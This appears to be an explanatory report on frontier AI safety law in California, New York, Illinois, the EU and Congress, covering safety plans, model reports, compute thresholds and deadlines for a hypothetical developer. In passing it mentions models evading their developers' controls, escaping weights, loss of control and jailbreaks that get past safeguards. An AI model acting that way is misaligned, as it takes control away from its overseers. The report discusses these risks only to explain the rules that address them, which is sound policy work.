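# Safety plans and compliance statements for frontier AI: what developers must write before training and release

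## What the documents are and which laws ask for them

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They can write programs, answer chemistry questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Only a handful of companies build them. Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states and the European Union have written rules for those companies, and most of the rules concern documents. A developer must write down how it will keep its models from contributing to very large harms and report what it found when it assessed each model.

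California's S.B. 1047 would have required a developer to adopt a safety plan before training began, and later to have a senior officer sign a statement that the company had complied. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The state laws that followed require a written plan, but they do not require it before training, and they do not require an officer's signature.

### Training, deployment and internal use

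A model turns inputs into outputs using numerical parameters called weights. Training adjusts those weights by exposing the model to data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic for the largest models. Lawmakers use that amount as a rough measure of capability. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law now in force in California, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data.

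Under the same law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving an outside laboratory access mainly for evaluation doesn't count. The developer may also use the model internally before deployment, and often during it, for instance to write code or help with research. This internal use has its own risks, since the model could get around its developer's controls.

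California's two bills treat internal use differently. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or S.B. 1047, applied the same duties to any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance as to a public release. S.B. 53 does not attach those duties to internal use. It instead requires a large developer to describe in its plan how it manages the risks of internal use, and to send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

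### Why written plans and not technical standards

In S.B. 53, California made safety frameworks compulsory instead of setting technical standards, such as a list of required tests with a score above which a developer may not release the model. The findings at the head of the bill contain no direct argument against such standards, but two of them bear on the choice. The frontier is moving quickly, and the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks as an industry practice. The legislature found, however, that reporting was not consistent or sufficient across companies.

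Politics probably mattered as much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. According to the paper, companies prefer a flexible framework because it leaves the decisions with them.

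Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, objected in November that "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She is partly right, because a large developer in California chooses what its plan commits it to. But those commitments then bind the developer, and the state can fine it for breaking them, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026).

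A company that is bound by its own plan has a reason to write it vaguely. S.B. 1047 offered some protection against this. A developer had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check them, and a court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could compare its plan with those of its peers. The framework section of S.B. 53 has no comparable protections. It lists the topics a plan must address but lets the company decide how much detail to give.

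The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, would go some way towards setting standards for the plans. It would require an Under Secretary of Commerce to issue minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

### The plan, the report and the statement

The safety plan is the standing document, and its name varies. In S.B. 1047 it was a "safety and security protocol", in the state laws it is a "frontier AI framework", and in the EU's Code of Practice it is a "Safety and Security Framework". In California a large developer writes one plan to cover its frontier models, reviews it at least once a year and publishes it on its website, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and security. In the plan, the company states how it will look for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The plan may not show whether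 a particular model is dangerous.

A model report describes work the developer has already done on one model. California calls it a transparency report, and the EU Code calls it a Model Report. In California, developers must publish one before or when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A "system card" or "model card", which developers commonly issue with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

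S.B. 1047 would not have required a separate public report of this kind. It would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to report the outcome of the assessment to the state's Attorney General in the compliance statement.

Unlike the safety plan and the model report, the compliance statement has a named person who answers for it. The California bill would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the statement, and the developer to send it to the Attorney General. The first statement would have been due within 30 days after the developer first released the model or first used it for something beyond training and testing, and another would have been due every year while the model remained in use. The officer would have vouched that the company had met its legal duties and described how the officer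 had verified this. The statement was meant to address cases where a company had a sensible plan and an accurate model report but had skipped a step it promised to take.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has been enacted, requires large developers in Illinois to keep a current "disclosure statement" on file with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but the listed contents include nothing about safety. From 2028 the Act also requires a yearly report about compliance, signed by the lead auditor, who comes from outside the company. The FRONTIER Act's sections on transparency and independent verification similarly require signatures from auditors and assessors rather than executives.

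California prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own safety plan, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This is the state's closest substitute for a signed compliance statement, but it doesn't require any officer to check whether the company complied and sign the findings.

### From Seoul to Springfield and Washington

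These requirements began with a voluntary agreement. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are named after the AI summit in Seoul. CSIS counts 20 signatories and ranks the commitments among the least demanding of the nine texts it compared. It suggests that this reflects negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The commitments cover a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework, but they don't protect whistleblowers. All nine texts include the same four elements, even those that carry fines.

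Meanwhile, California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, S.B. 1047, at the end of August 2024. Besides the plan and the signed statement, the bill required a developer to be able to shut a model down completely, prohibited release where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Industry strongly opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and then commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written S.B. 1047, also wrote the less demanding S.B. 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It took effect in January 2026.

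New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and an amended text followed in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to the California law, but requiring faster incident reporting and more detailed plans.

Illinois was next. Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315 on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the third state to use the same core template, and much of the Illinois text matches California's almost word for word. The main addition is a mandatory yearly audit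 by an outside party. CSIS reports that legislators in both California and New York had included this requirement in earlier drafts and then removed it.

The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act, enacted in June 2024, sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice describes steps a company can take to meet them. A company may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it must then show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and it may face more requests for information. According to Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, signatories were expected to comply from August 2025, and enforcement was to begin in August 2026.

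The United States has no federal equivalent. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader package, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

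The latest step in the House came on November 19, 2026, when Jacobs and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, published an outline of a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, without bill text. It includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers. The outline and Obernolte's proposal differ on state laws. According to its summary, Obernolte's proposal would replace a patchwork of rules with uniform national standards, while Jacobs calls the outline "a floor – not a ceiling" and would let states go further. Neither proposal had become law at the start of December.

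| Instrument | Kind | Standing in early December 2026 | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Signed May 2024 | Published safety framework |
| California S.B. 1047 | Vetoed bill | Dead since September 2024 | Pre-training plan; officer-signed compliance statement; audit report |
| California S.B. 53 | Enacted law | In force since January 2026 | Safety plan; model report |
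| New York RAISE Act | Enacted law | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, effective January 2027 | Safety plan; other duties close to California's |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Enacted law | Signed July 2026, effective January 2027; plan and audit duties from 2028 | Safety plan; model report; audit report; disclosure statement on ownership and contacts |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enacted law with a voluntary code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Safety plan and model report, for signatories |
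| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending federal bill | Introduced July 2026 | Safety plan; model report; audit report; for the largest developers, outside assessments of adequacy |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of a federal bill | Published November 2026, text to come | Safety framework; incident reports |

Much of S.B. 1047 became law in some form. S.B. 53 includes incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the risk assessment before release became the summary in the model report. S.B. 1047 required the plan before the first training run, but under S.B. 53 a company becomes a frontier developer only once it has begun to train a frontier model. A newcomer can therefore start its first run without a published plan. An established developer's existing plan already covers its next model.

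The later state bills that CSIS examined do not require a shutdown capability. S.B. 53 drops the earlier bill's duties on computing clusters and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, which was arguably the earlier bill's central provision. California instead requires the plan to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy. S.B. 53 also drops the duty to take reasonable care, though the legislature observes in the findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

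### What counts as severe harm

Each of these texts has to define the harm it addresses, because the definition determines what a plan must cover. S.B. 1047 defined an event, "critical harm", and covered likelihood in a separate test of unreasonable risk. S.B. 53 includes likelihood in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to harm above a stated size. Illinois uses the definition in California's S.B. 53 and specifies that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage.

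The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader and sets no minimum number of deaths. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess.

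| | S.B. 1047: critical harm | S.B. 53: catastrophic risk | EU: systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | "Mass casualties", left undefined, or for some harms $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No fixed figure |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
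| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Attacks by the model with no meaningful human oversight | Cyber offence |
| Models acting on their own | Serious crimes with limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; evading control | Loss of control |
| Manipulation of people | Not listed | Not listed | Harmful manipulation |
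| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing further | Other risks that fit the Act's general definition |

The differences in the row on cyberattacks are larger than they look. Suppose a criminal gang knocks out part of California's power grid using precise instructions from a model, which an ordinary person could not have found elsewhere. Nobody dies, and the damage comes to $700 million. Under S.B. 1047 this is a critical harm. It falls below S.B. 53's $1 billion threshold, and it would not count even if the damage doubled, because people directed the attack and S.B. 53 covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. S.B. 1047 also counted a series of attacks together, while S.B. 53 counts only a single incident. A signatory of the EU Code would have to consider the case under cyber offence regardless of the amount of damage.

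The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's definition but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model must not help with. If the gang's instructions counted as help in developing or releasing such a weapon, the bill would cover the attack at $1.4 billion in damage but still not at $700 million.

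## Finding out which duties apply and when

Whether a developer must write any of these documents depends mostly on how much computing power it uses to train a model and how much money it takes in or spends. The developer needs estimates of both before training starts, because the European Union's first deadline can fall before then.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the training software runs the model forwards to get a prediction, then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. A developer can therefore estimate the compute for a training run, in FLOP, as

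6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula in an annex. They don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The formula is for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these a developer should count only the active parameters, since the others do no arithmetic.

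The example developer is a hypothetical company planning a model with 200 billion active parameters, which it will train on 60 trillion tokens. Its first and longest run, called pre-training, will take

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (60 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the model had a trillion parameters in total and the company used that number in the formula, it would get 3.6 × 10^26, which is five times the correct figure.

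The company then plans to use another 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards whatever scored well. The formula fits this stage poorly, because the model may generate many attempts for each adjustment. The Commission's other method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reach, works better here. It is also a useful check on the pre-training figure. On the annex's assumptions for an H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second at peak, half of that in practice), 24,000 chips would finish pre-training in about 70 days.

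The total is 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP. Pre-training alone would leave the model 28% short of the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws, but S.B. 53 also counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The model therefore crosses that threshold about 70% of the way through reinforcement learning. It crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 much earlier, about 14% of the way through pre-training, after about 8.3 trillion tokens.

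The EU rules give more detail about which compute counts. The European Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out the compute for safety testing, failed experiments, training separate models that score the answers, and training any larger model whose outputs it used to teach this one. S.B. 53 mentions none of these items, so a developer in California has to decide for itself whether generating training data, for example, is part of the training run.

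That could matter for a company this close to the line. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. An error of that size wouldn't matter for a model at 11 times the EU threshold, but it could put the true total anywhere between 0.78 and 1.46 × 10^26, which could be below or above the US line. S.B. 53 doesn't specify a margin of error. The example developer would be wise to assume that it is over the US line.

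### Classifying the example developer

S.B. 53's definition of a frontier developer counts the compute that a company "intends to use" as well as what it has used. The example developer therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training, months before its total passes 10^26. If it had planned to stop at 7.2 × 10^25 and only later decided to add reinforcement learning, it would have become one when it made that decision. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same definition. The FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, leaves out the words about intention, so the company could argue that the bill doesn't cover it until its total passes the threshold.

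How much a frontier developer has to do then depends on its size. The example developer had revenue of $2 billion last year. Over the past three years it took in $3.5 billion and spent $6 billion developing AI.

| Law or bill | Test | Example developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 (in force) | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | $2 billion | Large frontier developer |
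| Amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same revenue test, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | $2 billion | Large frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier (pending) | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | $3.5 billion and $6 billion | Meets both tests |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier (pending) | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | $3.5 billion and $6 billion | Meets neither test |
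| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOP, with no revenue test | 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk |

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to pay for a yearly compliance audit, but not for the adequacy assessments that the bill requires of very large developers. All the American tests include affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company counts as large.

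Most businesses that use AI need to check only the compute test. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the example developer's model, that threshold would be about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

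### From the training decision to release

Suppose the example developer commits to the project on 1 March 2027, starts pre-training on 1 April, and spreads its reinforcement learning evenly over the 60 days starting 15 June. It plans to release the model in the United States and Europe on 1 October. It has signed the EU Code and has never trained a model above either threshold. Some of the project's engineers work in New York.

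| Date in 2027 | What happens or falls due | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Company commits to the run and estimates its compute | |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the European Commission | AI Act, Article 52(1) |
| Before 1 April | Disclosure statement in New York | RAISE Act |
| 1 April | Pre-training starts, and with it the duty to have a published safety plan | S.B. 53, RAISE Act |
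| 10 April | Run passes 10^25 FLOP, and the EU's systemic-risk duties begin | AI Act |
| 12 April | Last day to confirm the EU safety plan, after notice on 15 March | EU Code |
| 19 April | Last day to give the EU's AI Office access to the plan, if confirmed on 12 April | EU Code |
| 27 July | Total passes 10^26 FLOP; the state laws already apply | |
| 17 September | Two weeks before release, the Code's outer limit for the plan | EU Code |
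| 1 October | Release; model report due by now in both states, and full risk assessment in the EU | S.B. 53, RAISE Act, EU Code |

The first deadline can fall before a model reaches the compute threshold. Article 52(1), as published in the European Commission's *Article 52*, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission from when its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". A developer sets aside chips and budget before pre-training, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total compute then and notify based on that estimate. A company that waited for the run to pass 10^25 and then counted two weeks would notify on 24 April, almost six weeks late. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* also ties the duty to the provider's knowledge that it is developing such a model.

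The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, here 1.1 × 10^26, and explains the method. In it, the company may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, for example because it will fall well short of the most advanced models at the time. The company can't rely on planned safeguards to argue this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) makes the safety plan due four weeks after the notice or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier. If the company gives notice on 15 March, the plan is due eleven days after training begins. If it had given notice on 1 March, the plan would have been due on 29 March, before training. A company that is behind with its plan therefore has a reason to take the full two weeks to give notice, although the law asks for it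 "without delay". The second deadline matters only if the company releases the model within six weeks of giving notice, perhaps because late fine-tuning has pushed a nearly finished model over the threshold. Once the company has confirmed the plan, it has five business days to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to an unredacted version.

In California and New York, the duty to have a plan starts when a company becomes a large frontier developer, and neither law has a grace period. The FRONTIER Act would give a company until 90 days after it first qualifies or a year after enactment, whichever is later. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the example developer's plan, audit and federal registration would not be due before January 2028. The bill's duty to publish a model report has no such delay.

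Before it trains anything, the company must file the notice to the Commission and New York's statement, and it can complete both without having assessed any risks. The duty to have a plan starts when training starts or soon after. The model report is not due until release day, so outsiders may have no time to read it before the model is out.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law firm Davis Polk notes that California has no such requirement. Strictly, a newcomer becomes a frontier developer only when training starts, but the prohibition applies from that moment, so the company has to file beforehand to avoid a breach on the first day. If all of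 its engineers and computers were outside New York, it could wait to file until it released the model there.

The contents are mostly corporate details, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The company gives every name it does business under, its main address and its New York offices, and three contacts. A privately held company lists everyone who owns 5% or more, along with anyone who did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. None of this concerns safety, but the office may ask for more information, which could include the planned training compute.

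The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. It must also pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, on top of any other penalty under the Act. From 1 April to 1 October the penalty would total $183,000, a small sum for a company with $2 billion in revenue. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, and being left off that list may embarrass a company more than the fine does.

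### Whether the thresholds catch the right models

Governor Newsom objected to thresholds of this kind when he vetoed S.B. 1047. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

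Yet S.B. 53, which he did sign, has the same compute threshold, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models. The legislature accepted part of his argument, finding that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

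The counting rules strengthen his objection. Suppose the example developer uses its finished model to write 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a small model with 20 billion parameters on that text, a technique called distillation. Writing the text takes only forward passes, so it uses 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the small model uses 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 5.2 × 10^24 is about half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. It leaves out the 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP that went into the larger model, because the EU rules exclude that compute and S.B. 53 doesn't appear to count it either. If the small model kept a dangerous skill, the company could deploy it in California without a model report.

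More efficient training has a similar effect. The example developer's model is only 12% over the US line, so a method that used 11% less compute would put a model with the same abilities below it.

Cheaper computing causes the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. They can't all be among the world's most advanced models, which the threshold is meant to identify.

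The best argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training. On 1 March 2027 the example developer knows how much compute it will use, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so a test of the model's abilities could not trigger any duty at that stage. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but values it as a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. S.B. 53 directs California's Department of Technology to favor definitions that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

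One alternative is to regulate how people use AI. Zvi Mowshowitz argues against this in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, saying that once a developer has built an unsafe system, there is no way to enforce limits on its users, let alone on the system itself. This is a good reason to regulate development. Compute works well as a trigger for the early duties, but less well for the duties at release, because by then the developer can test the model.

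Revenue is a poorer guide to danger than compute because it mainly shows whether a company can afford the paperwork. If a company with $400 million in revenue trained the example developer's exact model, California would require only a basic report, not a safety plan or a summary of its risk assessments. The FRONTIER Act would cover that company if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. But a start-up that had spent $3 billion of its investors' money and had no product to sell yet would be outside both of the bill's tiers because its revenue would be below the $50 million minimum.

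Defenders of thresholds also point out that governments can update them, though the powers to do so vary. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary of Commerce review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, but the Under Secretary could only raise them. Raising them would help companies that became covered as computing got cheaper, but it would not extend the rules to a small, dangerous model.

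The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without new legislation, but it has been slow to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. Bertuzzi found that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update.

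EU law partly addresses Newsom's objection, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, which could be after release. The power also covers only general-purpose models, just as the American laws cover only models designed for generality. A model trained only on genetic sequences, for example, would probably fall outside all of these laws, however much compute its training used.

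## Writing the safety plan before training

The example developer needs a published safety plan on 1 April 2027, when its training run starts. The fullest legislative list of what a developer would have to do before training is in section 22603(a) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill never became law, but its list makes a good checklist.

### What S.B. 1047 would have required

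The practical requirements included cybersecurity to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with great skill and large resources. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run and every copy or derivative of the model under its control. A company that had published its weights would therefore not have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether shutting down might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example because a power company relied on the model.

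The developer also had to write a plan specifying protections that, if they worked, would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The plan had to identify a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, and describe in detail how the tests dealt with later modifications. The bill defined modifications broadly to include fine-tuning, giving the model new tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack might help after some fine-tuning, and a test of the original version would miss this. The tests also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous model.

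The plan also had to state the conditions for a full shutdown, but the bill didn't list any. A developer could start from the bill's definition of a safety incident, which covers a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of its controls, and unauthorized use to cause critical harm. A shutdown would help in most of these cases, but it wouldn't affect a stolen copy.

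The developer also had to describe how it could amend the plan, and designate senior staff to make sure that employees and contractors followed it as written. It had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show that copy to the Attorney General on request.

### What S.B. 53 and the EU Code drop and add

S.B. 53 is worded more loosely. According to the text in AGORA, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics. The list omits shutdown capability and the testing of derivatives. It includes several topics that were not separate items in the earlier bill's plan, such as national and international standards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal use.

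The EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires more structure. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's plan must set out trigger points, which are moments during development when the company will run quick, often automated tests. It must define risk tiers based on what a model can do and outline the safeguards each tier requires. It must also forecast when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must explain its assumptions.

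| | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | S.B. 53 (in force) | EU Code (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | In place before training, including against well-resourced attackers | How the company secures unreleased weights | A stated goal naming the attackers to withstand; measures may grow with the model's abilities |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and all copies under the developer's control, with stated conditions | Not listed | No standing capability, but no further development or release while risks are unacceptable |
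| Testing | Procedure for the model and its derivatives | How the company assesses models against its thresholds | Trigger points for quick tests, with reasons |
| Thresholds | A single legal test: unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company's own, in tiers if it likes | Measurable tiers for the four named risks, at least one of them not yet reached |
| Safeguards | Detailed description | How the company applies them after an assessment | Outline for each tier |
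| Later modifications | Detailed treatment in the testing procedure | How the company decides that a modified model needs a new report | Safety margin that allows for later improvements |
| Forecasts | Not listed | Not listed | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
| Internal use | Part of "operating" the model | Separate topic | Same risk criteria as development and release |
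| Responsibility | Designated senior staff | Internal governance practices | Who is responsible for each process |
| Changes to the plan | Procedure for amending it | Criteria that trigger an update | Process for updating and confirming it |

The forecast in a safety plan helps a company start its security work on time. Security takes a long time to build, so a company that expects its next model to reach a higher tier has to start before it trains that model. The regulator can also compare the forecast with the security budget.

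### Thresholds that an outsider can check

S.B. 1047 was meant to let outsiders check a developer's commitments. They can do so only if each commitment states what triggers it, what will be measured, when it is due and who is responsible. It should also state what the company will do in response to the result. Otherwise, the company can keep its promise to run a test and then ignore what it finds.

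METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a template that shows how to write parts of a safety plan, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Anyone may copy it, and it marks which passages derive from the EU Code and which from S.B. 53. The template leaves some blanks, including the reasons for its trigger points, and METR doesn't claim that following it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

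Its thresholds for cyberattacks are based on how long hacking challenges would take a median human expert. A model reaches the lower tier when it can solve eight-hour challenges with 50% reliability, and the upper tier when it can solve 40-hour challenges with the same reliability. For the lower tier, the developer needs security at Level 3 on a scale set by RAND, an American research organization. Level 3 is meant to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights. The upper tier requires Level 4, which is meant to stop sophisticated state-level attackers. Before making a lower-tier model available, the developer must also check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities, and monitor for misuse.

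Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a vaguer cyber threshold, which a model reaches by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Two competent testers could disagree about whether the same results meet this threshold, and the text wouldn't help them settle it. METR's version makes clear what the model has to do, though testers could still argue about whether the challenges were realistic.

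A plan that states a capability threshold as a percentage, without the number of challenges in the test and the pass mark, leaves the company free to choose them after it has seen the results. These choices affect how often the test misclassifies a model. Suppose the test has 20 challenges, and a model exactly at the threshold has an independent 50% chance of solving each one. If the pass mark is ten, the company will wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold about 41% of the time. Lowering the mark to eight cuts that chance to 13%, but a weaker model with a 30% chance on each challenge would then be counted as reaching the threshold 23% of the time.

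The EU Code also requires a safety margin for things this calculation ignores, such as improvements made after the test or capabilities the testers failed to draw out. There doesn't seem to be a good formula for the size of this margin. Anthropic used to specify a sixfold buffer but dropped the figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right size with confidence.

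A threshold for biological weapons is much harder to write as a task with a time limit, so METR's template uses a comparison that an outsider can check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each treated one of their models as possibly having reached a dangerous level of biological ability. The template presumes that any model with similar scores on the relevant benchmarks has reached that level too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise.

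Some thresholds are hard to check even though they have numbers. Anthropic has one for AI systems that speed up AI research, which it would consider met if the rate of AI progress doubled and the automation of research was plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, if computing and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it 81-fold. But to apply the threshold, someone has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, and much of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

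A safety plan also needs a measure of how well safeguards work. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic complained that OpenAI's voluntary plan, the Preparedness Framework (PF), didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". METR's template does better on this point. For biological risks, it requires the developer to verify that testers cannot find a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting past the safeguards, in thousands of hours of attempts.

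### Rewriting a vague promise

One commitment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is impossible to break because it only describes what the company may do. OpenAI "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations at appropriate trigger points", which may include the release of an updated model or a time when OpenAI has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. OpenAI could run none of these evaluations for a year and still meet the commitment.

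METR's template has the developer test at each doubling of "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods), after each stage of later training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. The example developer could use part of this and write:

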